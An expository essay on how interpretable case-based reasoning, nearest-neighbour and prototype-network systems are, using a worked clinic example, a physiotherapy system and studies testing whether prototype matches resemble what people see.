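# Interpretability of case-based and retrieval-driven decision systems

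## Deciding from stored cases, and why it is called transparent

In case-based reasoning (CBR), an artificial intelligence program chooses an action for a new situation, called the query, by finding similar past situations and reusing the actions recorded for them. Each record, called a case, describes the situation, the action taken and, usually, the outcome. The whole collection of cases is the case base. For example, a hospital program might compare a new patient with earlier patients and propose the treatment that the most similar ones received, without anyone having to write a general rule that links symptoms to treatments.

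The method began in the early 1980s with Roger Schank and his students at Yale, who studied how remembered episodes help people understand stories. It also drew on research on legal precedent. Leake (1996), in *CBR in Context*, distinguishes two uses. In interpretive CBR, the program classifies a new situation by comparing it with situations already classified, much as a tax lawyer argues for a home-office deduction by citing similar claims that succeeded. In problem-solving CBR, the program adapts an old solution to fit a new problem. Both uses assume that similar problems have similar solutions and that the types of problem a program handles tend to recur.

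Researchers have long called these systems transparent because they can show the user the cases they relied on. How much this explains depends on how the system gets from the query to the action.

### The cycle and the four containers

The standard description is a cycle that Agnar Aamodt and Enric Plaza published in 1994. Lopez de Mantaras, McSherry and colleagues (2006), in *Retrieval, reuse, revision and retention in case-based reasoning*, organise their review of the field around its four steps:

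1. Retrieve. The program scores stored cases against the query with a similarity measure, a function that says how alike two situations are. It keeps the few highest-scoring cases, or all those above a threshold.
2. Reuse. It takes over the action from a retrieved case, either unchanged or after adaptation, which means changing the action to suit the differences between the old situation and the new one.
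3. Revise. Someone tests the proposed action, by carrying it out, by simulating it or by asking an expert, and corrects it if necessary.
4. Retain. The program stores the query and the corrected action as a new case.

The last step keeps changing the case base, so a hospital that wants to explain a decision from last year needs the case base as it stood then. It may also need to know why someone kept certain cases and dropped others. Gates and Leake similarly note in *Evaluating CBR Explanation Capabilities* that past decisions about retention could form part of the explanation of a retrieval.

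The CBR literature, following Michael Richter, divides the knowledge that drives the cycle into four knowledge containers: the vocabulary, the similarity measure, the case base, and the adaptation knowledge. The vocabulary is the set of terms and features the cases use to describe the world, and the adaptation knowledge is often a set of rules. *CBR in Context* notes that the containers' contents overlap, so a developer can often choose where to put a given piece of knowledge. This is convenient for the developer but makes explanation harder.

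Suppose that patients over seventy need admission at lower readings than other patients do. A developer could record age in every case and collect plenty of cases from older patients, make age count heavily in the similarity measure, or write an adaptation rule that changes "send home" to "admit" for anyone over seventy. These choices might lead to much the same recommendations, but the doctor would see different displays. With the adaptation rule, the doctor sees an earlier patient who went home next to a recommendation to admit, and the reason for the difference is in the rule, not in any stored case.

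A retrieved case exposes only part of one of the four containers, yet most work on explanation has concentrated there. Gates and Leake classify sixteen projects that explain the behaviour of CBR systems. Seven centre the explanation on the retrieved case as a whole, which leaves the user to work out how it bears on the query. Two projects focus on the similarity measure and two on adaptation knowledge. The rest pick out key features or explain how the memory indexes its cases.

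### Which systems follow the pattern

Classical CBR systems are those built explicitly around the cycle, though many do not complete it. Leake reported in 1996 that many developers had found adaptation so hard that they dropped it and built programs that retrieve a case, propose it and leave the rest to a human user.

The k-nearest neighbours (k-NN) method is simpler still. The program finds the k cases most similar to the query and chooses the action by a weighted or unweighted vote among them. It has a vocabulary, a similarity measure and a case base, but no adaptation knowledge, and in its usual textbook form it neither revises solutions nor retains new cases. Classical systems often use k-NN only for retrieval.

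Prototype networks are neural networks that compare an input, typically an image, with a limited set of representative examples instead of with every stored case. These examples, called prototypes, are learned or selected.

The newest systems of this kind are language-model agents, programs in which a large language model chooses actions such as running a command or sending a message. Some of these agents keep a memory that includes records of past episodes. When a new task arrives, a retrieval program typically turns the task's description into an embedding (a list of numbers, produced by a trained network, that represents the text), finds the records with the closest embeddings and adds them to the model's input. The model then writes the next action. In CBR terms, the episodes are the case base and the embedding supplies much of the similarity measure. The adaptation knowledge is whatever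 the language model learned in training, which no one can print out as a list of rules.

### A worked example

In an invented clinic, staff take two readings from every patient, and a higher reading means a more severe condition. The case base holds five earlier patients. The query is a new patient with readings (5, 5), and the program must decide whether to admit the patient or send them home.

| Case | Readings | Action taken | Distance from the query |
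|---|---|---|---|
| A | (5, 4) | admitted | 1 |
| B | (7, 5) | sent home | 2 |
| C | (5, 8) | sent home | 3 |
| D | (9, 5) | admitted | 4 |
| E | (1, 2) | sent home | 5 |

Distance here is Euclidean, the straight-line distance between two points. Case E differs from the query by 4 on one reading and by 3 on the other, so its distance is √(16 + 9) = 5. A smaller distance means a more similar case. When the program weights its cases, each case's weight is 1 divided by its distance.

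In container terms, the vocabulary is the two readings, the similarity measure is Euclidean distance, and there is no adaptation knowledge because the program copies the action unchanged. The records are also somewhat inconsistent. Patient B had a higher first reading than the new patient and the same second reading but went home, while patient A was slightly less ill than the new patient but was admitted. The program's choice depends on how many cases it uses and how it weights them. With k = 1, it uses only case A and admits the new patient.

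### The claim in its proponents' words

Leake's 1996 statement concerns user acceptance, one of five problems he lists that CBR might ease. He writes that to trust a system, a user may need convincing that it derives its conclusions in a reasonable way. In his account, neural networks "cannot provide explanations of their decisions", and rule-based systems have to cite rules that the user may not fully understand or accept. A CBR system can present actual prior cases, which give "compelling support for the system's conclusions". The argument starts from a need to know how the system reached its answer, but the cases are offered as evidence that the answer is right.

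By the 2000s the emphasis had moved to the process. Nugent, Doyle and Cunningham begin *Gaining Insight through Case-Based Explanation* (2004) from the premise that "CBR is an interpretable process" and conclude that it supports explanation. Gates and Leake write that the CBR community has "long seen interpretability as a key advantage", and Schoenborn, Weber and colleagues, in *Explainable Case-Based Reasoning* (2021), describe the method as "widely noted for its transparency". Machine-learning researchers who count nearest-neighbour and prototype models as modern forms of case-based reasoning make a related argument that people can follow these models because people also solve problems by recalling similar ones.

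In the most recent large survey, *Empowering Explainable Artificial Intelligence Through Case-Based Reasoning*, Pradeep, Caro-Martínez and Wijekoon (2025) reviewed 101 articles and still credit CBR with "a naturally interpretable structure" that aligns closely with human decision-making. Yet they also want explanation mechanisms built into every step of the cycle. They say an explainable system should justify its similarity measure, explain how it modified the old solution, trace any corrections and give reasons for storing the new case. These additions suggest that only showing a similar case leaves much unexplained.

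The appeal to human reasoning is also weaker than it sounds. Lopez de Mantaras and colleagues, who are friendly to the method, point out that human retrieval depends more on surface properties than on deep similarities, "unlike most CBR systems". People also rely heavily on relations between the parts of a situation when they judge similarity, so systems that describe a case as a plain list of feature values, as k-NN usually does, are unlikely to be good models of human cognition. A doctor and a k-NN program may both use earlier patients to reach a decision but select different ones as similar.

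### Three claims under one word

Part of the trouble is that "transparent" can mean several things. Frode Sørmo, Jörg Cassens and Agnar Aamodt separated some of them in a framework of five goals that an explanation can serve, which Kofod-Petersen, Cassens and Aamodt (2008) restate in *Explanatory Capabilities in the CREEK Knowledge-Intensive Case-Based Reasoner*. Transparency, in their narrow sense, means explaining how the system reached its answer, while justification means explaining why the answer is a good one. The other goals are relevance (why the system asks a question), conceptualisation (what its terms mean) and learning about the domain. Kofod-Petersen, Cassens and Aamodt add that justification is often preferable to transparency, because showing the reasoning trace may not be enough and can even do harm.

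Their own example shows how easily the two goals can be confused. CREEK is a CBR system that links its cases to a network of general knowledge, and the team tried it out as a tool for recognising situations on hospital wards. For transparency, it draws a diagram of what a new situation shares with a stored one: the same nurse, the same roles, nearly the same time of day. For justification, it reports that the two times, 10:02 and 10:40, are 95 per cent similar, given that times in the system run from 09:50 to 16:10. But this figure mostly shows how the program computed a match, and gives little reason to think that it recognised the situation correctly. The figure is also slightly off because the program stores clock times as plain integers, which the team acknowledges is incorrect but considers good enough for matching. Measured in minutes, the gap is 38 out of 380, which on a simple proportion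 would make the times 90 per cent similar.

Transparency in this sense must be divided once more, because an account of how a system works can be true even if no one can follow it. That leaves three claims, each of which the clinic example can illustrate. Suppose the program uses k = 1, admits the new patient and shows the doctor case A.

*Faithfulness* means that the cases shown are the ones that produced the choice, and that they did so in the way described. Here the explanation is completely faithful because case A alone determined the choice. If all five cases had voted and the screen still showed only A, the doctor would see only one of the five cases behind the choice.

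*Understandability* means that a person who sees the cases can tell why the system made a choice and can predict its other choices. Suppose the next patient has readings (6, 5), a little worse than the last. The doctor, having seen case A, would reasonably expect the program to admit this patient too. But the program sends the patient home, because the nearest case is now B, at a distance of 1, compared with about 1.4 for A. The earlier explanation was true, but it didn't show where the program's decisions change.

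*Justification* means that the cases shown are good reasons for thinking the choice correct. Patient A was slightly less ill and was admitted, which seems to favour admission. But if A stayed only because nobody was at home to look after them, the case gives little reason to admit a patient who has family to help. Nobody could learn why A stayed from the two readings or from any calculation based on them.

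Faithfulness is the strongest argument for CBR, but it holds only if the cases shown to the user determined the decision, and often they did not. Pradeep and colleagues describe "twin" systems, in which a neural network makes the prediction and a separate CBR component retrieves similar cases to explain it. Leake (2022), in *Case-Based Explanation*, distinguishes between cases retrieved by criteria that match the factors in the actual decision and cases retrieved by an unrelated measure of similarity. He argues that either kind can help a user trust an answer, but only the matched kind can support trust in the system that gave it. This distinction is close to the one between justification and faithfulness, and in practice a user looking at a similar case on a screen may be unable to tell which kind it is.

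### Readable cases and readable features

Even when the cases did decide the matter, a system that reasons from them is only as readable as the cases and the features it uses to compare them. A reader can easily take in a patient described by two readings, but not one described by four hundred laboratory values, and an embedding of several hundred unlabelled numbers means nothing to them. Showing the original text or image instead of the embedding is only a partial help, because the program compared the numbers, and the reader cannot check whether the resemblance they notice is the one that led to the match. Older systems had a version of this problem. *CBR in Context* mentions some educational programs that stored video clips as cases. Students could watch the clips, but the programs had no access to their content.

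Jonathan Dodge raised related objections in a 2022 position paper, to which Leake's paper is a reply. Dodge argued that explanation by cases relies on distances that may only weakly reflect what matters in the domain, that the same distance can mean different things in different regions of the space, and that the case descriptions may leave out relevant features. He concluded that developers should avoid such explanations unless the underlying system is k-NN or something similar. Leake concedes these difficulties but replies that CBR researchers have found workable features in many domains, and that a system can explain its similarity measure as well as its cases. That seems right, but it gives up the simple claim that the cases alone explain a decision, since the similarity measure now needs explaining too.

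Schoenborn and colleagues consider the argument that case-based learners which build no abstract model might count as black boxes too. They respond that every decision rests on specific cases and that a reviewer can see how each attribute affected the result. This is plainly true of the clinic's k-NN system, because anyone can redo the calculation with a pencil. They are defending faithfulness, though, and redoing the calculation does not show the reviewer whether the two readings were the right things to measure.

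Readable features do not guarantee that a case justifies a decision, either. Leake discusses an experiment on car insurance in which an applicant was told that the decision was based on thousands of similar cases. The explanation described one of them, Claire, aged 38, who had 18 years of driving experience, drove 850 miles a month, occasionally broke the speed limit and had one accident in the following year. This case is easy to understand, but accidents are largely a matter of chance, so one similar driver's accident is poor evidence about another's, and Leake thinks scepticism is justified here. He concludes that cases can explain well only where reasoning from cases would work well, which requires a domain where similar problems have similar solutions, good cases, and a case base that covers the problems likely to arise.

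### Size, error and poor match

The clinic example has five cases, which fit on one screen, so it meets those conditions about as well as an invented example can. Real systems depart from those conditions in three main ways.

The most common difficulty is the number of stored cases. An exhaustive search takes time proportional to that number, as Lopez de Mantaras and colleagues note, so developers of large systems organise the memory in advance or search only part of it. Some of these shortcuts return cases that are close to the query but not the closest. The doctor can read five cases and see that B and C support the opposite conclusion, but with five million she sees only those the program selects, and she cannot judge from one example whether it is typical of the rest.

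Errors in the case base affect justification first. If a clerk typed "admitted" for patient A, who in fact went home, the program with k = 1 admits the new patient because of a typing mistake, and its explanation is still faithful. Because the program displays the case, a doctor who remembers patient A might catch the error, but to other doctors the precedent looks as solid as any other. Recorded outcomes would help, and Leake (1996) describes the ability to store failures as warnings as one of the attractions of CBR. The clinic's table has no column for outcomes, so it cannot show whether sending B home was wise.

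A plain k-NN program finds a nearest case for every query, even one that resembles nothing in the case base. If a patient at the clinic has readings of (20, 20), far beyond anything on record, the program returns case D, at a distance of about 18.6, and admits the patient. Admission is probably sensible for someone so ill, but D is hardly the reason. The assumption that similar problems have similar solutions does not apply to dissimilar problems. Unless the screen also shows the distance, this explanation looks just like the one for the patient at (5, 5).

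## How the system judges similarity

The clinic program ranks its cases by Euclidean distance, which gives a one-point difference in the first reading the same weight as a one-point difference in the second. This is a design choice, and a different one can change which patient appears at the top of the doctor's screen.

### The usual formula

Classical CBR systems usually calculate similarity in two stages. A local similarity measure compares the query with a case on a single feature, such as age, and gives a number from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (a full match). A global measure then combines these numbers into a weighted average:

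similarity(Q, C) = (w₁ × sim₁ + w₂ × sim₂ + … + wₙ × simₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Q is the query, C is the stored case, sim₁ is their local similarity on the first feature, and w₁ is that feature's weight. Dividing by the sum of the weights keeps the result between 0 and 1.

Euclidean distance can also be weighted. For two features, the weighted distance is √(w₁ × d₁² + w₂ × d₂²), where d₁ and d₂ are the differences between the query and the case on each feature. The clinic program sets both weights to 1.

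Anyone can check such a calculation by hand. But developers still have to choose which features to include, how fast local similarity should fall as two values move apart, and how large each weight should be. They can ask experts, let an algorithm fit the weights to past data, or give every feature the same weight, which is also a judgment about how much each feature matters.

### Setting the weights in a physiotherapy system

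SupportPrim PT is a Norwegian CBR system that helps physiotherapists choose treatments for muscle and joint pain. Granviken, Vasseljen and colleagues (2024) describe in *Decision Support for Managing Common Musculoskeletal Pain Disorders* how they built it from the records of 105 patients. The system compares these records on 29 weighted features.

Five of the features illustrate the calculation. Mental distress has a weight of 8. The patient's expectations, sleep and ability to work have a weight of 4 each, and the number of painful sites has a weight of 2. Patient A matches the query patient fully on everything except mental distress, where the local similarity is 0.8. The weighted sum is (8 × 0.8) + 4 + 2 + 4 + 4 = 20.4 out of a possible 22, so the similarity is 0.93. Patient B has the same level of mental distress as the query patient but differs in sleep, expectations and painful sites,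 and scores 0.87. On these figures, B would overtake A if the weight on mental distress rose above 14.

The team built a good deal of medical knowledge into the local measures. Where possible, they used the smallest difference that matters clinically to a patient. On the numeric pain scale this is two points, so scores within two points of each other count as identical. Where the literature had no such figure, the team agreed on one. Some measures are deliberately uneven. A patient who is physically active five days a week counts as fully similar to one active six or seven days, but a patient who is never active is only 0.4 similar to one active one day a week. These choices seem sensible, but a physiotherapist who saw only the matched patients and their treatments could not infer any of them.

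The global weights took more judgement. The team built one version with equal weights and another with weights derived from data, but chose weights based on expert knowledge to emphasise the evidence on what predicts recovery. They adjusted these weights using 14 patients of five known types, checking whether the system retrieved a patient of the same type. They also raised the weights of features they believed were important for choosing a treatment, such as insomnia and mental distress. The team agreed on the weights among themselves, and they list as a limitation that the process "did not follow a formal consensus method", since such a method could have produced different weights.

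Granviken and colleagues then checked the measure against two established questionnaires. On a 100-point screening questionnaire for long-term disability, the most similar patient differed from the query patient by 9.3 points on average. If the scores follow a bell curve with the reported standard deviation of 15.6, two patients picked at random would differ by about 17.6 points on average, so the system does considerably better than chance. However, the team acknowledges that the questionnaires partly overlap with the 29 features, so good agreement was to be expected. The check shows that the system finds patients who gave similar answers, but not that those patients would benefit from the same treatment. The team planned a randomised trial to find out whether the system helps.

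### The same patients in a different order

Suppose a senior doctor at the clinic decides the second reading deserves more attention, and a programmer multiplies all differences in it by three, leaving the patients and their records unchanged. This is the same as a weight of 9 in the weighted formula, because the formula squares the differences.

| Case | Action taken | Original distance | Distance with the second reading tripled |
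|---|---|---|---|
| A | admitted | 1 | 3 |
| B | sent home | 2 | 2 |
| C | sent home | 3 | 9 |
| D | admitted | 4 | 4 |
| E | sent home | 5 | 9.8 |

Case B is now the nearest. A program with k = 1 would reverse its decision and send the new patient home. With k = 3 and a weighted vote, the program uses B, A and D. The two admitted patients contribute 1/3 + 1/4 = 0.583 and B contributes 1/2 = 0.5, so the program still admits the new patient, but the first case on the doctor's screen is now a patient who went home. Case C, which was third on the old list, is no longer listed.

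Both lists are faithful, since each shows the cases the program used. But neither shows that somebody tripled the second reading, or that the order depends on it. A doctor who wanted to challenge the decision would probably argue about patients A and B, even though the disagreement is about how much the second reading matters. Recording a length in feet instead of yards also triples the number, so a change of units can have the same effect by accident unless the program rescales its features first.

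### Similarity that a network learns

Hand-set weights are little use for photographs because a single pixel means nothing on its own. Instead, a trained network turns each image into an embedding, and the program measures the distance between embeddings. Training determines which images end up close together, and there are no named features to read or list of weights to dispute.

ProtoPNet, the prototype network that Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced in *This Looks Like That*, is an influential attempt to keep this kind of comparison visible. They trained it to identify 200 species of birds. Given a new photograph, it works as follows:

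1. A convolutional network, a standard type of image-processing network, turns the photograph into a grid of 7 × 7 cells. Each cell holds an embedding that corresponds to one patch of the image.
2. The program measures the distance between every cell and every prototype. There are ten prototypes for each species, 2,000 in all, and each one is the embedding of a patch from a training photograph.
3. It converts each squared distance d into a similarity score, log((d + 1) / (d + ε)), where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A smaller distance gives a higher score.
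4. For each prototype it keeps only the highest of the 49 scores, which shows how strongly that prototype is present somewhere in the photograph.
5. It multiplies these scores by weights, adds them up for each species and converts the totals into probabilities.

For a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the bird's head scored 6.499 against a prototype of a woodpecker's head, and its wing scored 4.392 against a prototype of a wing. These scores and those of the species' other prototypes make up the total for "red-bellied woodpecker". The size of a score is hard to interpret. Few people would guess from these two scores that the wing is almost three times as far from its prototype as the head is. If ε is small enough to ignore, the head and wing scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.0015 and 0.0125, or distances of about 0.04 and 0.11.

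Each prototype starts as a point in the embedding space. Training pulls at least one patch of each photograph towards a prototype of the correct species and pushes the photograph's patches away from prototypes of other species. The program then replaces each prototype with the nearest real patch from a training photograph of the same species, so that each prototype can be shown as a picture. The last stage adjusts the weights, mainly to reduce reasoning of the form "it is this species because it does not look like that one".

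Chen and colleagues describe the reasoning process as transparent and stress that the network uses its explanations to classify the image, whereas other explanations are constructed afterwards by a separate method. Their claim is correct about the arithmetic, because the scores shown on the screen determine the species. Accuracy was at most 3.5 percentage points lower than that of the same networks without prototypes.

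"This looks like that" is a stronger claim because it implies that the two patches resemble each other in a way a person could recognise. Training rewards embeddings that separate the species, whether or not the patches look alike to a person. Chen and colleagues inspected the results and found that the patches nearest to a prototype generally showed the same thing, such as the heads of black-footed albatrosses. Most exceptions were patches of background, which they could remove automatically. This is reasonable evidence about ordinary photographs, but it doesn't show whether the network matched the heads because they were heads.

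### Tests of whether the matches look alike

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, turned the assumption into a requirement that two patches get a high similarity score if and only if people see them as similar. They tested both directions of this requirement on ProtoPNets trained on the same collection of bird images.

For the first, they took photographs that the network classified correctly and picked a prototype that matched a sensible place, such as a head prototype that matched the bird's head. To move the match elsewhere, they then changed the pixels by at most 8 steps on the 255-step brightness scale, too little for a person to notice. The head prototype now matched the bird's stomach with a very high score, and the network still classified the species correctly. Across 200 photographs, they could move at least one of the five best-matching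 prototypes 99.5 per cent of the time for one network and 93 per cent for another.

This kind of noise takes deliberate effort and full access to the network, and Hoffmann and colleagues do not find the result very surprising. In their other, more worrying test, they heavily compressed the training photographs of 100 randomly chosen species as JPEG files, a change people can barely see, and left the other 100 species alone. The networks were right on 80 to 82 per cent of test photographs with the same pattern of compression, but on only 45 to 50 per cent of the original photographs. They had evidently learned to use traces of compression as a clue to the species. The explanation still showed a patch of one bird beside a patch of another, so a user could not tell that compression had influenced the result.

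The same problem can occur without an attack. A hospital could easily create it by collecting most of its scans of sick patients from one machine and most of its scans of healthy patients from another. A strange match is easy to spot in bird photographs, but Hoffmann and colleagues point out that people are much less able to notice one in medical images.

They also tried compressing a random half of the images during training. This brought accuracy on the original photographs back to between 76 and 78 per cent and made the scores much less erratic, but did not remove the problem completely. It is an easy remedy for a developer who already suspects compression. Training the networks on deliberately disturbed images cut the success rate of the pixel attack to 34 and 27 per cent, but also lowered accuracy on normal photographs from 76 and 80 per cent to 56 and 59 per cent.

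Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, tested whether the pictures matter. They trained three versions of ProtoViT, a later prototype network built on a vision transformer, to identify birds. They then replaced every prototype with the closest patch from a collection of car photographs and trained the network a little further. The three versions identified 84.5, 86.1 and 87.2 per cent of the birds correctly with bird prototypes, and 77.8, 83.6 and 85.7 per cent with car prototypes. In one explanation, the most important reason for calling a bird a least auklet is that its eye resembles a car headlight, with a score of 3.23 out of 4.

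A user would presumably notice the cars, at least if the display showed more than small patches. More importantly, high accuracy is no evidence that the prototypes mean anything to a person. The network calculates with embeddings, so 2,000 similarity scores can be useful measurements of an image regardless of which photographs they came from, especially when further training can adjust the weight of each score.

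Baniecki and Biecek conclude that prototype networks are "at most explainable, but uninterpretable". They argue that people see a resemblance between two bird patches because they expect one, and that using cars as prototypes only makes this habit noticeable. I would not go quite that far, because the experiment replaced the prototypes on purpose and so does not show how often the bird patches of a normally trained network mislead people.

 

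*This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025) reviews 53 papers on prototype networks. Its updated version, based on a literature search from January 2026, still describes the gap between the network's similarity and human similarity as unresolved. In one of its examples, the network ProtoTree gave similarity scores between 0.960 and 0.993 to pairs of patches that may look quite different to a person. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023), which used human annotators, also concluded that similarity between embeddings does not match people's understanding of similarity. All of these tests used images, so they don't show whether the same mismatch occurs in the text embeddings that language-model agents rely on.

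### Training on human judgements

If ordinary training does not reward resemblance that people can see, a developer can add a reward for it. Liu, Tian and colleagues did this in *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support* (2023) for telling butterflies from moths and chest X-rays with pneumonia from normal ones.

They first collected judgements of similarity from crowdworkers. Each question showed a reference image and two candidates, and the worker chose the candidate that looked more like the reference. This produced 4,000 judgements for the insects and 2,000 for the X-rays. They then trained a network on two goals at once, with equal weight on each. One was to classify the images correctly. The other penalised the network by

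max(d(reference, chosen) − d(reference, rejected) + 1, 0)

where d is the Euclidean distance between two embeddings. The penalty disappears once the image that the worker chose is closer to the reference than the rejected one by at least 1.

In a test of the result, participants saw a new image with one example from each class and were asked which class the image belonged to. They did not see the network's own prediction. Some participants saw the nearest neighbours chosen by an ordinary classifier, some saw those chosen by the network trained on human judgements, and some saw random examples.

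| Source of the examples | Butterfly or moth: correct answers | Chest X-rays: correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| Random examples | 77.5% | 65.9% |
| Network trained on human judgements | 95.3% | 79.1% |

The ordinary classifiers were about 97 per cent accurate on both tasks, but for the insects their nearest neighbours helped people less than random examples did. For the X-rays, nearest neighbours and random examples were about equally unhelpful. A network can therefore be very good at a task and still choose examples that help people make decisions no more than random examples would.

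Liu and colleagues also asked people directly which network's neighbour looked more like the new image. People preferred the retrained network's neighbour only 53 per cent of the time for the insects, and there was no significant difference for the X-rays. That preference is surprisingly small compared with a gain of 35 percentage points in accuracy. The direct comparison used only neighbours from the same class as the new image, so perhaps most of the benefit came from the examples of the other class. The participants also had no medical training, and radiologists might judge similarity quite differently.

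A simulation supports the idea that the human judgements themselves made the difference. The researchers used a set of invented insects and a simulated person who made the choices. When they replaced the person's similarity judgements with ones derived from the class labels, so that any two insects of the same class counted as similar, the simulated person's accuracy fell from 94.9 to 72.3 per cent. This was lower than the 89.7 per cent reached with the ordinary classifier's neighbours.

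Liu and colleagues use the same embedding to classify an image and to pick the examples shown with it. They decided against picking examples with a second network that only imitated human similarity, because the examples would then come from a different representation from the one behind the prediction. They call this persuasion rather than justification. Their method is still less faithful than k-NN, because the network classifies the image from its embedding without using the neighbours shown on the screen.

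### Explaining the score itself

If a similarity score is a weighted sum, a program can explain it completely by printing the terms. For patient A in the physiotherapy example, the display could show that the match lost 1.6 of its 22 possible points, all of them on mental distress. The physiotherapist could then see the difference and the weight the authors gave it, and disagree with either.

A researcher can test what an embedding-based similarity score depends on by changing the image and watching the score. Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020) do this for ProtoPNet in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*. Their program makes five copies of a photograph, one each with altered hue, saturation, contrast, shape and texture, and compares the same patch of each copy with the same prototype. The importance of hue, for example, is the original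 similarity score minus the score after the hue is changed. Averaging these importance values over the training photographs, with more weight on those that match the prototype well, gives a general description of what the prototype responds to.

One prototype shows webbed feet. According to the program's output, their hue matters far more than their shape, though most people would assume the opposite, and the best matches from other species have red feet. Another prototype appears to show a red eye, but the network matches it by the pattern of dark and light stripes around the eye, so it also matches birds with black eyes. A user who saw only the pictures would have predicted the network's behaviour wrongly in both cases, so these explanations make the network easier to understand as well as adding detail.

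The method has limits that Nauta and colleagues partly acknowledge. Smoothing away texture can also alter shape slightly, so the five numbers are not fully separate. There is no correct answer to check them against, so the team had to rely on inspecting the images that matched best. The program also measures only the characteristics that somebody thought to alter. Traces of JPEG compression, for example, might be counted under "texture" or not appear at all.

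Other researchers have changed the networks instead. PIP-Net, a prototype network from 2023, trains on pairs of altered copies of the same image and is rewarded for giving both copies similar embeddings. This is meant to keep patches that look different from ending up close together. PIP-Net also has no stage that replaces prototypes with training patches, so substituting cars for birds does not work on it. Elhadri and colleagues credit it with prototypes that fit human intuition better, but note that it still does not show what a prototype means. The more recent LucidPPN separates out the role of colour but leaves shape and texture unexplained. Some projects show several patches for each prototype, which narrows down the possible meanings. Others ask people to reject bad prototypes or train the network further on their preferences. These feedback methods work poorly when a prototype mixes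 several concepts, because people cannot tell what they are approving.

Baniecki and Biecek recommend a different design, the concept bottleneck model, for applications where security matters. This model predicts named features from the image, then uses them to classify it. A user can read and dispute these features, much as a physiotherapist can with the 29 features of SupportPrim PT. However, the original design requires someone to label the features in the training images. The model also does not compare the image with earlier examples, so it cannot show the user a similar case.

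## How retrieved cases are combined into a choice

A similarity measure only ranks the stored cases. The program still needs a rule for choosing one action from the top-ranked cases, and two sensible rules can produce opposite actions from the same ranking.

### Majority and weighted votes

In a k-NN program's majority vote, each of the k nearest cases counts once:

votes(a) = the number of the k nearest cases in which staff took action a

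The program chooses the action with the most votes. A distance-weighted vote gives nearer cases more influence. With the clinic's weights, the score of an action is:

score(a) = Σ 1 / d(Q, C), summed over the k nearest cases C in which staff took action a

Here d(Q, C) is the distance between the query Q and the case C. For the new patient at (5, 5), the result depends on the rule and k.

| Rule | For admission | For sending home | Choice |
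|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest case only | A | none | admit |
| Majority of three | 1 | 2 | send home |
| Weighted vote of three | 1.000 | 0.833 | admit |
| Majority of five | 2 | 3 | send home |
| Weighted vote of five | 1.250 | 1.033 | admit |

With k = 3, the doctor sees cases A, B and C in the same order under both voting rules, but the majority vote is to send the patient home and the weighted vote is to admit the patient. The three cases alone therefore don't determine the decision, and an explanation that shows them is incomplete unless it also gives the voting rule and the value of k. With k = 4, the majority vote is tied 2 to 2, so the explanation would also need the tie-breaking rule.

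Developers often add a small constant to the distance before calculating a case's weight, because an exact match would otherwise make the program divide by zero. If the clinic's programmer chose 1 as the constant, case A's weight would fall from 1 to 0.5, while B and C would have 0.333 and 0.25. The weighted vote of three would then favor sending the patient home, by 0.583 to 0.5. Any constant above about 0.41 has this effect. But a tiny constant gives an exact match so much weight that it outvotes all the other cases.

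### Counting results as well as actions

A vote copies what people did in the past, whether or not it turned out well. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler brought results into the calculation with case-based decision theory, which they published in 1995. The standard theory of decisions under uncertainty, expected utility theory, asks a decision-maker to list the possible states of the world and give each a probability. Gilboa and Schmeidler wanted a theory for situations in which people cannot draw up such a list but do remember similar problems. In their theory a case consists of a problem q, an act a and a result r. The value of an act in a new problem p is:

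U(a) = Σ s(p, q) × u(r), summed over all remembered cases in which the act was a

The function s measures how similar the two problems are, and u measures the utility of the result, or how good it was. The decision-maker chooses the act with the highest U.

Suppose each record in the clinic example also had an outcome, worth +1 if the patient did well and −1 if they came to harm, and that similarity is 1 divided by distance. If all five patients did well, U is the same as the weighted vote of five, and the program admits the new patient by 1.250 to 1.033. If patient A instead caught a serious infection on the ward, the value of admission drops to −1 + 0.25 = −0.75, and the program sends the new patient home. Case A, which had been the main support for admission, is now the main evidence against it. A screen that showed "most similar patient: admitted" without the outcome would badly mislead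 the doctor.

An act that nobody has tried has a value of 0, because the sum has no terms. Zero therefore works as an aspiration level. Under the theory, the decision-maker chooses a familiar act if one has a positive value and an untried act if all the familiar ones have negative values. This is reasonable, but it is awkward for a system that explains its choices by showing precedents. When the chosen act is untried, the system has no case of it to show, so it would have to show the failures of the alternatives.

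The sum also favours acts that people have used often. Ten middling results of +0.2 outweigh one excellent result of +1 if all the past problems are equally similar to the current one. Gilboa and Schmeidler considered a version that divides the sum by the total similarity and so compares averages.

Neural episodic control, which Alexander Pritzel and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2017, uses an average of this kind to play Atari video games. A network turns the current screen into an embedding h. For each action the player could take, the program keeps a separate memory of earlier situations. Each entry holds an embedding hᵢ and a number Qᵢ, an estimate of the total reward that followed when the program took that action there. The program then calculates the value of each action in the current situation:

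Q(a) = Σ wᵢ × Qᵢ, where wᵢ is proportional to 1 / (‖h − hᵢ‖² + δ) and the weights sum to 1

The expression ‖h − hᵢ‖ is the Euclidean distance between the two embeddings, and δ is a small constant. The sum covers the 50 nearest entries in that action's memory. Except for occasional random moves, the program takes the action with the highest value.

When outcomes are averaged separately for each action, a case's distance affects how much it counts in its own action's average, but a close match does not in itself favour that action. If all five of the clinic's patients did well, admission and sending home would both average 1 and tie, even though the nearest patient stayed in hospital.

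A full explanation of one move would be long, because an Atari game can offer 18 actions and a single choice may draw on 900 remembered situations, most of them about actions that the program did not take. The value Qᵢ in each entry is also partly a prediction. It combines the rewards that the program received over a stretch of play with the program's forecast of what would come afterwards, and the program revises the value if the same situation returns.

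### Measuring what one case contributed

When a choice is based on several cases, a user may want to know which of them mattered most. The simplest measure is each case's share of the vote. In the weighted vote of three, the weights add up to 1.833, so case A has 1/1.833 = 54.5 per cent of the vote, B has 27.3 per cent and C has 18.2 per cent. These shares describe the actual calculation and require no extra computation.

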